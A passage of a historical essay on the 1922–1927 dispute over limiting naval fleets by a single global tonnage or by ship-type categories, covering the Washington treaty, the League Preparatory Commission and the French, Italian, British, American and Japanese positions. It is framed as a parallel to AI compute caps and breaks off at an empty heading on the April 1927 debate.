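# One total or a limit for each ship type: the dispute over naval tonnage, 1922–1936, and what it suggests for caps on AI computing

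## The Washington treaty of 1922 and the ships it left unlimited

Between 1922 and 1936 the five largest navies, those of the British Empire, the United States, Japan, France and Italy, limited their fleets by treaty. Their governments measured fleets in tons but disagreed about how to set the limits. France and Italy wanted a single total for each navy, then called global tonnage, which each state could divide among battleships, cruisers and submarines as it liked. Britain, the United States and Japan wanted a separate limit for each type of ship, known as category limits. They argued about this in a League of Nations commission and at several naval conferences, and the dispute became moot when tonnage totals lapsed at the end of 1936. A similar choice, between one pool of computing and separate limits for separate uses, arises in proposals made since 2023 to cap the computing used for artificial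 intelligence.

The five powers signed their first treaty in Washington on 6 February 1922, after a conference that began the previous November. Cost was a principal motive. The historian Fanning (1994) recounts in *Peace and Disarmament* that the navy was the largest single expense in both the Japanese and American postwar budgets. Both countries had also committed to much bigger fleets. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the Japanese parliament had voted for eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, and Congress had approved the biggest naval expansion in American history.

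### The ships and the ton

Battleships carried the heaviest guns and armour afloat, and admirals built their fleets and war plans around them. Battlecruisers gave up some armour for speed. The treaty classed both as capital ships. It defined a future capital ship as any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that exceeded 10,000 tons or carried a gun of more than 8 inches in calibre (the width of the bore). It defined an aircraft carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons designed exclusively to carry, launch and land aircraft, so the limit on carriers did not apply to those of 10,000 tons or less.

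Cruisers were smaller and did more kinds of work. In the First World War they mainly scouted for the battle fleet, but a cruiser could also operate alone, raiding merchant ships, guarding convoys or laying mines. Fanning puts their normal displacement at 6,000 to 7,500 tons. Destroyers were even smaller. They were fast ships that attacked with torpedoes and protected other vessels against submarines. Submarines had done enormous damage to British merchant shipping during the war, so the British feared them, and navies that could not afford many battleships valued them. Diplomats of the period called all three types auxiliary vessels.

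A ship's displacement is the weight of water it pushes aside, which equals the ship's own weight. That weight changes with what is on board, and each country measured it differently. The treaty, published by His Majesty's Stationery Office as *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), introduced a common measure called standard displacement. It counted the ship complete, fully manned and ready for sea, with ammunition, provisions and drinking water, "but without fuel or reserve feed water on board" (feed water is the supply for the boilers). The ton was the British one of 2,240 pounds, or 1,016 kilograms. Leaving out fuel helped a navy whose ships had to cross the Pacific, because the large fuel load they needed no longer reduced the weight available for guns. Naval Gazing (2018), a website on naval history, calls the definition a useful compromise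 and points out that no ship was ever actually in the condition it describes.

Tonnage is a crude measure of fighting strength. The American delegates defended it as the simplest one available, since gun calibre, speed and armour usually increased with a ship's size.

Two kinds of limit used this measure. A quantitative limit caps how much a state may own in all, and a qualitative limit caps the size or guns of a single ship. The treaty set both for capital ships. None could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun above 16 inches, and Britain could own 525,000 tons in all, enough for fifteen ships of the maximum size.

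### What the treaty fixed

| State | Capital ships, total tons | Aircraft carriers, total tons | Cruisers, destroyers and submarines, total tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 | no limit |
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | no limit |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | no limit |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | no limit |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | no limit |

Dividing the totals in the capital-ship column by 105,000 gives the Washington ratio of 5:5:3:1.67:1.67, though writers often round the last two figures up to 1.75. The carrier column keeps 5:5:3 for the three larger navies but gives France and Italy about 2.2 each. The Washington negotiators had already set different proportions for different types of ship. They also kept the two totals separate, and no article allowed a state to give up carrier tonnage in return for more battleships.

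The navies were to reach these replacement totals as old ships wore out. At the start, the British could keep 580,450 tons of capital ships and the Americans 500,650, and the schedule of scrapping and building would not bring the two level until 1942. American naval officers complained that this was not real parity.

The schedule listed new capital ships one by one for Britain, the United States and Japan, each of 35,000 tons, until the first two had fifteen and Japan nine. France and Italy refused such a list. Each attached a note reserving the right to use its capital-ship tonnage as it thought advisable, provided that no ship exceeded 35,000 tons and the sum stayed within its total. France could build five ships of 35,000 tons, for example, or seven of 25,000. This freedom applied only to capital ships, but it is the earliest example in the treaties of what both countries later asked for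 across the whole fleet.

The gap in the last column came from a quarrel about submarines. France insisted on 90,000 tons, more than half its allowance of capital ships. The British answered that they could not then limit cruisers and destroyers, their main defence against submarines. Fanning thinks that only an American guarantee of French security could have broken the deadlock, and the United States refused to give one. In December 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed limiting individual ships and leaving their numbers unrestricted. The treaty barred warships other than capital ships and carriers from exceeding 10,000 tons, and future warships other than capital ships from carrying guns above 8 inches. A state could build as many cruisers as it could pay for within those limits.

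The Washington treaty therefore set limits by category but left some categories out. Whether the 5:5:3 ratio should apply to those categories was in dispute from the day the treaty took effect, 17 August 1923. When the powers deposited their ratifications that day, the French representative made a declaration, which His Majesty's Stationery Office printed with the treaty. It said that, in the French government's view, the ratios for capital ships and carriers did not express the relative importance of each power's maritime interests and could not be extended to other categories of ship.

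### Building up to the ceiling

The limit was well above most cruisers then at sea. Britain's Hawkins class came closest, at 9,750 tons with 7.5-inch guns. These ships had impressed American officers in London during the war, and in 1920 a rear admiral proposed ten 10,000-ton scout cruisers to the General Board, the senior officers who advised the US Navy on ship design. The 1922 limit therefore matched a ship that at least one navy already wanted.

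The treaty also changed the reasons for building a cruiser. It had suspended the construction of most new capital ships for ten years, so the cruiser became the largest gun-armed warship a navy could freely order. The treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so an admiral who ordered anything below the maximum had to expect that his ships would one day meet stronger ones.

The American General Board thought the new Omaha class, at 7,050 tons, lacked the range for the Pacific, where the United States had few bases. It wanted a range of 10,000 miles, a speed of 35 knots and 8-inch guns, all within 10,000 tons. The gun was the least obvious of these choices. A 6-inch shell weighed 100 pounds and a sailor could load it by hand, while an 8-inch shell weighed 250 pounds and needed machinery, so the bigger gun fired more slowly. The Board concluded from its own studies that the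 8-inch gun would score fewer hits but fire a greater weight of shells. The Board chose it anyway, and Fanning suspects it did so simply because the gun was larger. A memorandum cited the old American principle that a ship should carry the heaviest armament possible for its size.

Designers had to sacrifice armour. The British ran into the same trouble. In February 1926 the controller of the Admiralty, the department that ran the Royal Navy, judged that the new Kent and London classes were overgunned and poorly protected, and suggested reducing the guns to 7 or 7.5 inches. Japan used the largest guns allowed even on ships below the tonnage limit. It laid down four 7,100-ton cruisers in 1923 and 1924, and ministers told the House of Commons that these and Japan's 10,000-ton ships would all have 8-inch guns (Hansard, 1926).

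How fast each country built depended a good deal on domestic politics. In 1923 the British naval staff recommended seventeen 10,000-ton cruisers. The prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, presented cruiser building partly as a way to relieve dockyard unemployment, and the short-lived Labour government that followed cut the planned number from eight to five. Congress was slower. The U.S. Navy's General Board asked for sixteen large cruisers, but Congress authorised eight in 1924 and at first paid for two. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, in the five years after the treaty the Royal Navy laid down almost twice the warship tonnage of the American and Japanese navies combined.

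Two counts from 1927 show the result. Hansard (1927) records the British government's tally of all cruisers. In June, the American magazine Time counted what it called super-cruisers, the new type with 8-inch guns that cost about $10 million each.

| Navy | All cruisers, January 1914 | All cruisers, February 1927 | New 8-inch cruisers, June 1927 |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Empire | 112 | 48 | 14 |
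| United States | 35 | 32 | 2 |
| Japan | 34 | 33 | 4 |
| France | 32 | 16 | 3 |
| Italy | 23 | 14 | 2 |

The last column is rough, because it includes ships still under construction and the Japanese figure seems to leave out the 7,100-ton ships. Even so, every navy had fewer cruisers in 1927 than in 1914, and the British Empire had fewer than half as many. The navies were competing in the size and guns of their new ships, not in cruiser numbers as is commonly thought, and the Americans were far behind. In February 1927, according to Hansard (1927), the British Empire had eleven cruisers of all kinds under construction, Japan six and the United States two. By November the American figure had risen to eight, all of 10,000 tons, according to a later answer in Hansard (1927). The Royal Navy then had eleven 10,000-ton ships on the way, though its programme to 1929, also set out in Hansard (1927),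 included smaller cruisers too.

### Rome, 1924, and the Preparatory Commission

To close the gap, the naval powers could meet again among themselves, as three did when President Calvin Coolidge called a conference in 1927, or the League of Nations could act. Article 8 of the League's founding Covenant declared that peace required the reduction of armaments "to the lowest point consistent with national safety", and told the League's Council to draw up plans. The Treaty of Versailles added some pressure. It restricted Germany to a small army and a navy with no ship above 10,000 tons, and presented this as the first step towards a general limitation of arms, so German governments asked when the others would follow.

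The League began with navies, and with the states that had not been at Washington. In September 1922 its Assembly recommended an international conference, and the Council put the extension of the Washington principles to non-signatory states on the agenda, as a minister told the Commons in Hansard (1923). Naval experts from sixteen powers, by Time's count, met in Rome in February 1924 to prepare for the conference. In a cable printed as the Auckland Star's *The Navy Ratio* (1924), American officials gave two reasons for staying away: attending would tacitly recognize the League, which the United States had declined to join, and Russia would be there.

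The Washington treaty froze the proportions of the existing fleets at a lower level. When a conference of experts applied this method to smaller navies, every government had a reason to argue that its present fleet was the wrong starting point. The experts met in private, so the figures here come from press reports collected in the Auckland Star's *Conference on Naval Strength* (1924). Sweden accepted its existing 60,000 tons. Norway, Denmark and the Netherlands asked for increases and got them. Greece asked for equality with Turkey, which had no delegate there. Spain wanted 105,000 tons and got 80,000, the same as Brazil, Chile and Argentina. The Soviet delegation asked for 490,000 tons, not far short of the British capital-ship total, arguing that Russia faced four seas and needed four fleets. The conference declined to consider the Soviet figure.

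That summer the League's Council decided that the differences were too fundamental for a conference and passed the question back to the Assembly. The British government opposed asking the experts to try again. The League of Nations Union (1924), a British society that campaigned for the League, wrote in its magazine *Headway* that most states disliked a rule that fixed existing proportions, but that the alternative, giving each nation a force to match its needs, could lead to "interminable argument". Neither objection depended on the size of the navies concerned, and both came up again when the large naval powers tried to limit their cruisers.

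In December 1925 the League made a broader attempt. It set up the Preparatory Commission for the Disarmament Conference, consisting of the states on its Council and others with a special interest, to draft a single convention for armies, navies and air forces. The commission was to settle the text and leave blanks for the figures, which a full conference would fill in later.

This time the United States accepted the invitation, to the surprise of the British foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain. The Dawes Plan of 1924 had put German reparations on a schedule and the Locarno agreements of 1925 had guaranteed the Franco-German border, so Europe now looked settled enough for disarmament to be practical. American opinion favoured it. Coolidge also wanted a cheaper navy and hoped that an agreement would spare him the cruisers his admirals were asking for. His secretary of state, Frank Kellogg,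 agreed reluctantly because he would have preferred separate conferences for land, sea and air. Fanning reports that Kellogg wanted the Commission to extend the 5:5:3 ratio to auxiliary vessels, which France had ruled out in its declaration of 1923.

France and Britain already disagreed about the scope of the work. The British wanted to limit weapons ready for immediate use, above all warships, while the French wanted to limit a country's whole power to make war, on land and in the air as well as at sea. When the Commission opened its first session in May 1926, its members had not even agreed whether the draft should leave one blank for each navy's entire fleet or one for each type of ship.

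## 1926: why France and Italy wanted one total and Britain wanted limits by type

A draft with one blank for total tonnage would allow different fleets from a draft with a blank for each ship type, even if the figures added up to the same sum. Let t(i) be the tons that a navy owns of type i, such as battleships or submarines. A global tonnage limit requires only that the t(i) add up to no more than a total, T. Category limits require t(i) ≤ C(i) for every type, where C(i) is the ceiling for that type. When the ceilings add up to T, every fleet that obeys the category limits also obeys the global limit. The reverse does not hold, because a navy can stay under T and still own far more submarines than their ceiling would permit.

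Transfer falls between a single total and limits by type. A state may exceed the ceiling for one type by a set margin, m, if it gives up the same tonnage in other types. Each type must satisfy t(i) ≤ (1 + m) × C(i), and the sum must still stay within T. This is the same as limits by type when m is zero, and only the total matters when m is large enough. The methods therefore differ in degree, and a compromise could require little more than agreeing on a value for m, although the delegates of 1926 argued as if they had to choose between opposed principles.

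### An invented navy under each rule

A hypothetical navy has a limit of 300,000 tons, of which 50,000 are submarines of 1,000 tons each. A rival's admirals want to know the largest submarine fleet they might face.

| Rule | Most submarines | Tons left for all other ships |
|---|---|---|
| One total of 300,000 tons | 300 | 0 |
| Category limits, 50,000 tons for submarines | 50 | 250,000 |
| The same limits with a 10 per cent transfer | 55 | 245,000 |

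The London treaty of 1930 later used the same ten per cent margin. Governments were warier of submarines than the last row suggests. In December 1930 Britain agreed that navies of up to 100,000 tons could move tonnage freely between categories, but only for surface ships, as the Evening Post's *Naval Tonnage* (1930) reported. If submarines were excluded in this way, the last row would also be 50.

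The legal maximum is 300 submarines, but no sane government would build that many, because it would have to scrap every other ship it had. Suppose instead that the navy discards surface ships only when they wear out, that they last twenty years, and that the same tonnage reaches that age each year. Then 12,500 tons of surface ships leave service annually. If the government uses all of that tonnage for submarines and replaces old submarines one for one, it has 112 submarines after five years and 300 after twenty.

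The time needed to build a submarine gives the rival some warning, but not much. At Washington in 1921, the United States proposed letting a navy replace a submarine after twelve years and lay the new keel a year before that, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Submarines and Disarmament Conferences*. The drafters therefore seem to have thought a submarine took about a year to build.

Cost is harder to judge. An advisory committee to the American delegation estimated that keeping 100,000 tons of submarines fully manned and ready cost about $30 million a year. At that rate, upkeep is $15 million a year for 50 boats, about $34 million for 112 and $90 million for 300. Only part of the increase is a net cost, because the navy no longer pays for the ships it has discarded. The cost of building submarines is also less of a constraint than it looks, since the government would have had to replace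 its worn-out ships anyway. If submarines cost the same per ton as the new 8-inch cruisers, about $1,000, then building 12,500 tons a year costs $12.5 million, slightly more than one large cruiser. Submarines probably cost more per ton, but not enough to make such a programme unaffordable.

A navy that has not built up to its limit is more worrying. If the invented navy owns only 190,000 tons of surface ships, it has 60,000 tons unused. Under one total it can add 60 submarines without scrapping anything, giving it 110. Under category limits it can add none, or five with a 10 per cent transfer. After these corrections, one total still permits about twice as many submarines within a few years as category limits do, though not six times as many.

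### France: a short budget and a long coast

France was in much this position. It had not built all the tonnage the Washington treaty allowed, and under one total, each 35,000-ton battleship it went without would have left room for thirty-five 1,000-ton submarines. Money was short. When the French Senate ratified the treaty in 1923, Time reported that the navy minister said France must rebuild its fleet, but only in proportion to its means. According to Fanning, the French government worried most about Germany, which had more industry and a higher birth rate, and cared more about land forces than ships.

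France still had a good deal to defend at sea. In its February 1927 reply to Coolidge's invitation, which the U.S. State Department published, it cited its coasts and the safety of its sea communications. It argued that each power should receive "a global tonnage that it remains free to divide" according to its needs. In *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, the historian Hall (1982) writes that the French navy regarded its cruisers, destroyers and submarines as an absolute requirement, set by long trade routes and a scattered empire rather than by the size of other countries' fleets.

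For a navy with these tasks and little money, the submarine was attractive. The American advisory committee of 1921 had called it "particularly an instrument of weak naval powers". The committee reasoned that a navy that dominates the surface does not need surprise, but a weaker navy can use it to threaten a stronger one with a form of attack the stronger one cannot yet counter. France owned 31,391 tons of submarines at the time of the Washington conference, so the 90,000 tons it demanded there would have nearly tripled its force. The U.S. Naval Institute article, written while the Preparatory Commission was sitting, concluded that the French still considered unlimited submarine tonnage essential to their security. One total would still have limited how many submarines France could build, but France would not have had to agree to a separate figure for them.

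In May 1926 Joseph Paul-Boncour, the head of the French delegation, presented global tonnage as part of a wider French scheme for land, sea and air forces. He also wanted some means of enforcing the limits. The French had insisted since at least 1924 that disarmament must come with guarantees of security, and Paul-Boncour's British counterpart, Lord Robert Cecil, complained that France was once again asking the other League members for such a guarantee. The British and Americans could therefore suspect that any concession on tonnage would lead to demands on other subjects.

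The French case for flexibility holds regardless of these motives, because a category limit writes into a treaty a guess about which ships will matter, and the guess may be wrong. In 1914, as Hall recounts, navies still regarded the big gun as the decisive weapon, because submarines, mines and torpedoes had made little difference in recent wars. By 1917 submarines had brought the Allies close to defeat. If a treaty in 1913 had set generous limits for battleships and small ones for destroyers, Britain would have been badly equipped for the war it fought. A state with a small budget has the most to lose from such a mistake, because it cannot afford to protect itself by building up to the limit in every category.

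The French also made a weaker argument, which appealed to the equality of states. Under one total, every government can choose the make-up of its fleet without foreign consent, whether its navy is small or large. But the totals would differ, and states would still have to agree on them, which they had failed to do at the Rome conference of 1924. One total reduces the figures in dispute from four or five per state to one, but that figure determines a navy's rank, and governments cared a great deal about rank.

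### Italy's claim to equality with France

Italy cared about parity with France most of all. Hall calls the Italians "content, even flattered" to have been given the same capital-ship tonnage as France at Washington. France wanted more, and its naval adviser, Admiral de Bon, asked for 350,000 tons, twice what the Americans had offered. The prime minister, Aristide Briand, gave way on capital ships, but to satisfy his admirals he told de Bon to refuse any discussion of limits on smaller ships, in which France meant to stay well ahead of Italy.

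The telegram *The Ambassador in Italy (Fletcher) to the Secretary of State* reports how Dino Grandi, an under-secretary speaking for Mussolini, explained the Italian position to the American ambassador in February 1927. Grandi called relations with France extremely delicate, and he did not want to risk at a new conference the prestige that Italy had won at Washington. He expected the French to accept parity in the smaller ships as well, though French policy in 1921 gives little support to that expectation.

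Italy could not have afforded to match France ship for ship. Its formal reply to Coolidge, which a New Zealand newspaper summarised under the headline *Armaments*, put its naval budget at 300 million lire a year. At the exchange rate of the time, that was under $20 million, less than the price of two large American cruisers. The reply also mentioned Italy's four colonies and its unfavourable position in the Mediterranean, where it had sea routes to protect.

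These circumstances help to explain why one total suited Italy. Parity required only that Italy's total equal France's. Within that total Italy could build whatever it could pay for, and submarines appealed to it for the same reason they appealed to France. A few years later, according to a summary by the Comms Museum, the Italian government argued that only the submarine stood some chance against battleships, which weaker navies lacked. Equal limits for each type could also have established parity, but Italy would have had to win agreement on each of four or five types from a French government that intended to refuse.

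By December 1929 Italy had invited France to name the lowest total it could accept and had promised to take the same figure, however low, according to the newspaper report *Finding Basis For Armaments Discussion*. A low common figure would have constrained France while requiring Italy to give up almost nothing. France proposed instead that the two countries compare their specific needs, which would have favoured France because it had two coasts and a larger empire.

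France and Italy both wanted a single total for each navy but disagreed about how large the totals should be. They could vote together in 1926 only because the Preparatory Commission was leaving the numbers blank.

### Britain: food, cruisers and the memory of the U-boats

Britain imported much of its food. Its reply to Coolidge, printed in the newspaper report *Naval Limitation*, cited the special geographical position of the Empire, the length of the routes between its parts and the need to protect food supplies. The German submarine campaign had shown how exposed those routes were. As Hall points out, battleships were useless against submarines. The Allies defeated the submarines only with very large numbers of destroyers and escort vessels, which Britain could not have supplied without American help.

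Foreign submarines alarmed the British even though Britain had more submarine tonnage than any other power, 75,000 tons at the start of 1922. An enemy submarine near the Channel could do far more harm to Britain than a British submarine could do to France, which could bring in supplies by land. A treaty that counted a ton of submarines as equal to a ton of battleships would have ignored how much more the submarines threatened Britain.

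Britain's other concern was its cruisers. In 1921 Admiral Beatty, the professional head of the Royal Navy, had argued that the number Britain needed depended on its colonies and commerce, not on the strength of other navies. Cecil repeated the argument when the Preparatory Commission met in May 1926. He said the number of British cruisers depended largely on overseas commitments and so might not be a proper subject for agreement, but he saw no reason why governments should not agree to make each cruiser smaller.

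The French said something very similar about their own smaller ships, and concluded that a country with peculiar needs should be free to choose its own mix. The British preferred category limits because they wanted many cruisers and also wanted to keep their place in battleships. Under one total, every extra cruiser would have left less tonnage for other ships. Under category limits, Britain could ask for a large cruiser allowance on its own merits and leave the battleship ratio alone. The Spectator (1927) thought that the French rule would probably leave Britain without enough ships to police the Empire. That would follow only if the total were too low, but the British had reason to fear that it would be. Other governments would have seen a total large enough for all Britain's cruisers as a claim to supremacy, and would have asked for more themselves.

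### The Americans and the Japanese

Kellogg's plan to extend the 5:5:3 ratio required a separate limit for each type of ship. In the summer of 1926 his government sounded out Britain about another conference based on this plan. Britain preferred to leave cruisers and smaller ships as they were, according to the newspaper report *Naval Armament*.

A comparison by the Navy League, a British society that lobbied for a strong fleet, helps to explain the American interest in separate limits. As The Wanganui Chronicle's *The Naval Limits* (1926) summarised it, the United States had more destroyers than Britain and Japan combined, and eleven more submarines, but fifteen fewer cruisers than Britain. Under a single total, the American destroyers, many of them left over from the war, would have made up for the missing cruisers on paper. Only separate limits would have revealed the shortage of cruisers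 and entitled the United States to build more.

Hugh Gibson, the American delegate, met Cecil privately in Geneva in September 1926. Gibson said his government wanted a "navy second to none", so that Britain could never again interfere with American trade as it had in its wartime blockade of Germany. Cecil answered that Britain did not object to equality, and that what mattered was the absolute number of its cruisers. Admiral Hilary Jones, Gibson's naval adviser, then went to London, where Beatty told him that Britain accepted equality in all categories but could not accept a 5:3 ratio with Japan in cruisers. Fanning doubts that Beatty meant it, since many of his colleagues disagreed and he had recently held another view himself. Even so, the two sides had agreed on a method and a ratio without mentioning any tonnage figures. A treaty could satisfy both only if the Americans were willing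 to build, or at least to have the right to build, as many cruisers as Britain thought it needed.

Japan had wanted 70 per cent of America's capital-ship tonnage and had accepted 60. According to Hall, its naval leaders considered the higher ratio necessary but feared an unlimited building race even more. Under category limits, Japan could argue for 70 per cent in cruisers or submarines without challenging the capital-ship ratio it had already signed, whereas talks on a single total would probably have started from 60. That this was Japan's motive is an inference from what it asked for before and afterwards, but it fits Japan's position in 1926 better than a dislike of submarines would.

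Japan valued submarines as scouts and as a defence against an attacking fleet, and at Washington it had joined France in rejecting an American proposal to freeze its submarine tonnage. Many American officers also valued them, and a board of senior officers appointed in 1924 called submarines an essential part of national defence. So of the three large navies, only Britain supported category limits chiefly as a way to restrict submarines.

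### How much surprise category limits would prevent

The best argument for category limits was predictability. Warships take years to design and build and then last for decades, so admirals have to plan far ahead. With category limits, an admiral knows the most submarines and the most cruisers each rival can own, and he can plan for those numbers. Under one total he knows only their combined tonnage. To be safe, he must prepare for several different fleets, although his rival will build only one of them, and he must do so within a fixed total of his own.

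Cecil made a different argument in April 1927, recorded in the newspaper report *Geneva Discussions*. He said the French method opened a wide door to competition in the size and gun power of ships. This argument is less convincing, because a limit on the size and guns of each ship prevents such competition equally well with one total or several, as the Washington rules for French and Italian capital ships had shown. One total for each navy would even have slowed the competition in 10,000-ton cruisers, since each one would have left less tonnage for other ships.

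A defender of the French method could also reply that both sides were free to change their mix of ships, so if France built more submarines, Britain could build more destroyers. But Britain would have responded only after learning of the French programme, and would have had to give up cruisers or battleships to make room within its total. A duty to announce building plans in advance, an idea the Commission took up in 1927, would have helped with the delay, but Britain would still have had to give up other ships.

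Category limits also leave some room for surprise, because they prevent a state from moving tonnage between categories but allow any change within one. The wider the category, the larger the possible change. A single limit for all cruisers would let a state replace three ships of 6,000 tons, armed with 6-inch guns, with nearly two of 10,000 tons, armed with 8-inch guns. A single limit for all auxiliary vessels would let it replace cruisers with submarines, which was the change the British most wanted to prevent. Narrower categories give better warning, but they require states to negotiate more figures and leave less freedom for a state that has misjudged its needs.

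The British and French governments both knew that a ton of submarines threatened Britain more than a ton of battleships. The French thought a weaker navy was entitled to that advantage, and the British wanted a treaty that would limit it. If a ton of any type had been equally dangerous to everyone, Britain would have had little reason to insist on limits by type.

### The experts of Sub-Commission A

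The Preparatory Commission's first session soon stalled on these differences. It adjourned on 26 May 1926 and referred the technical questions to two sub-commissions, one economic and one military. The military one, Sub-Commission A, consisted of an army, a navy and an air expert from each country. They were supposed to say how governments could measure and limit armaments, and to leave policy to their superiors.

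By early July the discussion had narrowed to navies. Walter Roberts, the British delegate, described it as "tortuous and at times heated". The French and Italians then persuaded a majority of the naval committee that governments should compare fleets by total tonnage only, regardless of ship type. In the House of Commons on 14 July, a member asked whether this conflicted with the principles of the Washington treaty. William Bridgeman, the minister responsible for the navy, agreed that it did, but said the decision dealt only with methods of comparison and did not affect the British building programme (Hansard, 1926).

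Bridgeman was right that how to measure fleets and how to limit them are separate questions. The experts could have compared navies by total tonnage and still recommended a separate limit for each type. But measuring by total tonnage favoured the countries that wanted a single limit. Suppose two navies each have 300,000 tons, but one has 50 submarines and the other has 112. They are equal by the majority's test, so a government that objects to the 112 submarines has no agreed measure to show that anything has changed.

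Britain joined a minority report, but accounts differ on who else did. Fanning lists the United States, Chile and Argentina. Kellogg, the American secretary of state, added Japan in a telegram of April 1927, *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in Argentina (Cable)*, which refers to a declaration in favour of limiting navies by class, as at Washington. Fanning may have left Japan out, or there may have been two documents, one on comparison and one on limitation, and Japan signed only the second. Either way, Japan supported limits by class by the time the experts finished.

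The membership of the majority is less certain. It included France and Italy. The *Journal de Genève*, a Swiss newspaper, also named Czechoslovakia, which had no navy, and Poland, which had hardly any. The newspaper complained that such states were trying to impose decisions on the British Empire and the United States. The complaint had some merit, because each state's expert had one vote, while the Washington treaty gave Britain, the United States and Japan about four-fifths of the capital-ship tonnage it allotted. But the Commission was drafting a convention for every country, and a state with a small fleet or none had a legitimate interest in the rules for any ships it might later build.

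The vote could not bind any government. Austen Chamberlain, the foreign secretary, told the Commons that day that the experts had to forward all minority reports to the Commission, and that a government still in the minority at the final conference could reserve its freedom of action. A majority of countries with small navies could decide what the experts recommended, but a limit would have little effect unless the countries with large navies signed it.

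Jones doubted that the two sides could ever agree. He wrote home that the French and Italians were hostile to everything done at Washington, and that the talks seemed to be moving on a circle "of infinite radius". When the meetings resumed on 2 August after a recess, the experts also quarrelled over a French proposal for international supervision of armaments, which the Americans and the British opposed. In September Jones quoted with approval a Swedish delegate who had said the trouble with the group was that it consisted of "technical experts working under purely political instructions". Jones was thinking of the French, but his own delegation also had political instructions, since Kellogg had ordered it to uphold the Washington ratios.

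Sub-Commission A adopted its report on 7 November, according to a question in Hansard (1926). In March 1927, Chamberlain told the Commons that the report was voluminous (Hansard, 1927). By then the British and French governments had stopped waiting for the experts to agree, and each had written a complete draft convention.

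## March and April 1927: three drafts and a deadlock in the League commission

Before the Preparatory Commission met again, President Coolidge asked the other four Washington powers to let their delegates at Geneva negotiate a separate agreement, outside the Commission, to cover the types of ship that the 1922 treaty had left unlimited. He explained the request in his *Special Message to Congress on Naval Armament Limitation Negotiations* (1927), dated 10 February. According to Fanning, Coolidge was disappointed with the Commission's progress and alarmed by a British decision to build sixteen heavy cruisers.

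The French government declined on 15 February. The American ambassador sent home a translation of the reply in *The Ambassador in France (Herrick) to the Secretary of State*. The French objected first that five powers would settle rules that other states would later have to accept, at least in principle, without having discussed them. They thought this defensible for battleships, since hardly any other states had them, but every navy had smaller ships. They added that the Rome conference of 1924 had shown how states reacted to rules made in their absence.

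The reply then presented a global tonnage, which each state could divide freely among ship types, as one of two general principles that French delegates had "caused to prevail" in the technical commissions. The other was that naval limits must depend on what states agreed for armies and air forces. "Prevail" overstated the result, a majority vote that bound nobody. But the French government argued that it had taken its stand before all the nations at Geneva and could not accept the American proposal without publicly recanting. A government has much less room to bargain over a principle it has announced to the whole League than over how many submarines it needs. The French cabinet had now limited its own room to compromise, probably on purpose.

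Italy refused about a week later. In its formal reply, it relied on the same link between all kinds of armament and all powers, and argued that a limit had to be universal to work. Fletcher, the American ambassador in Rome, reported a narrower private explanation, that no effective naval limitation was possible in the Mediterranean until Italy's relations with France improved. According to Fanning, the ambassador also believed that Mussolini had wanted to attend but that the general staff and Fascist leaders had prevailed over him.

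The Americans tried again in March. In the State Department's *The Acting Secretary of State to the Ambassador in France (Herrick)*, they assured the French that they had no fixed ratio in mind for French tonnage and hoped France would be represented "in some manner". The Evening Post's *To France and Italy* (1927) reported that they told Italy a partial agreement could not endanger it, because any agreement would be open to revision. This was a fair answer to Italy's written objections, but it did not address Italy's rivalry with France. Neither country changed its mind. Britain and Japan accepted, and the three governments arranged to meet in Geneva in June. The Commission's spring session was therefore the last chance that year for all five to settle the method together.

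### The British draft

The session opened on 21 March, and Cecil presented the British draft convention at once. He had given the French a copy some days earlier because parts of it had already appeared in the French press. According to a cable headed *Limiting Naval Armaments*, each state would accept the Washington treaty and observe limits on the tonnage and gun calibre of any one ship, and on the number and total tonnage of its ships in each class. The draft left the figures blank, and the convention would last ten years.

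A state could exceed its figures if it was at war, if a rebellion threatened it, if an emergency required serious military operations, or if the League's Council agreed. These exceptions were wide, and the British draft included no international inspection to check their use. States would only report their planned military spending to the League each year.

The draft limited the number of ships as well as their tonnage, which went further than the category limits at Washington. Under a tonnage limit alone, the invented navy with 50,000 tons of submarines could build 100 boats of 500 tons instead of 50 boats of 1,000. A second limit of 50 boats would prevent that. Cecil considered the limit on the number of ships more important than the limit on tonnage.

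But a limit on numbers gives every navy a reason to make each ship as large as possible, so the British also wanted a maximum size for a single ship. They also wanted to save money. In May a minister told the House of Commons that a 10,000-ton cruiser cost £2,140,000 and a 6,000-ton cruiser with 6-inch guns cost £1,150,000, as the League of Nations Union (1927) reported in *Headway*. A year's upkeep cost £215,000 for the larger ship and £150,000 for the smaller. If all the powers accepted smaller cruisers, Britain could build almost two of them for the price of one 10,000-ton ship.

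### The Italian scheme and the first French table

According to the League of Nations' 1930 report on the Commission's work, the Italian delegation could agree only to a single total tonnage for each navy, which the state would divide as best suited its national interests. In return, each state would tell the League's Secretariat the characteristics of every warship it planned to build, at least six months before laying the keel.

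The notice would have given other navies useful warning. If a submarine took about a year to build, they would have learned of each new boat, and what kind it was, about eighteen months before it could go to sea. The warning would have been longer for a cruiser, which took longer to build. The Italian scheme would have reduced secrecy, but a state could still have built as many submarines as its total allowed.

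Paul-Boncour presented the French draft on 23 March. It covered more than the British draft, adding limits on military spending and naval personnel as well as international supervision of the whole convention. Gibson reported in *The Chief of the American Representation on the Preparatory Commission (Gibson)* that Paul-Boncour had tried to meet the American position by proposing a new permanent disarmament commission in place of the League's existing bodies. This did not satisfy Kellogg, who objected to supervision whoever carried it out. Gibson privately called Paul-Boncour an "impenitent idealist".

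The French at first proposed a table for navies with two columns, neither of which mentioned types of ship. In the first column, each state would enter the tonnage it required for its security and the defence of its national interests, and in the second, the tonnage it was to reach before the convention expired.

For example, a state might enter 700,000 tons in the first column and 500,000 in the second. Only the second figure would apply while the convention lasted. The first would record a larger claim, so that nobody at the next conference could treat 500,000 tons as the state's estimate of its needs. That was probably the first column's purpose, since France had protested in 1923 against any use of the Washington ratios as a precedent.

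The second column gave a tonnage to reach, where one would expect a tonnage not to exceed, so it read like a building programme. According to The Spectator's *Disarmament* (1927), the British argued that the French policy meant no disarmament at all and possibly an increase. This was true, but the Washington treaty had already given the United States a ceiling for capital ships above its existing fleet.

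The Commission now had two complete drafts. It set them side by side and began going through them clause by clause, in what it called a first reading.

### The debate of early April

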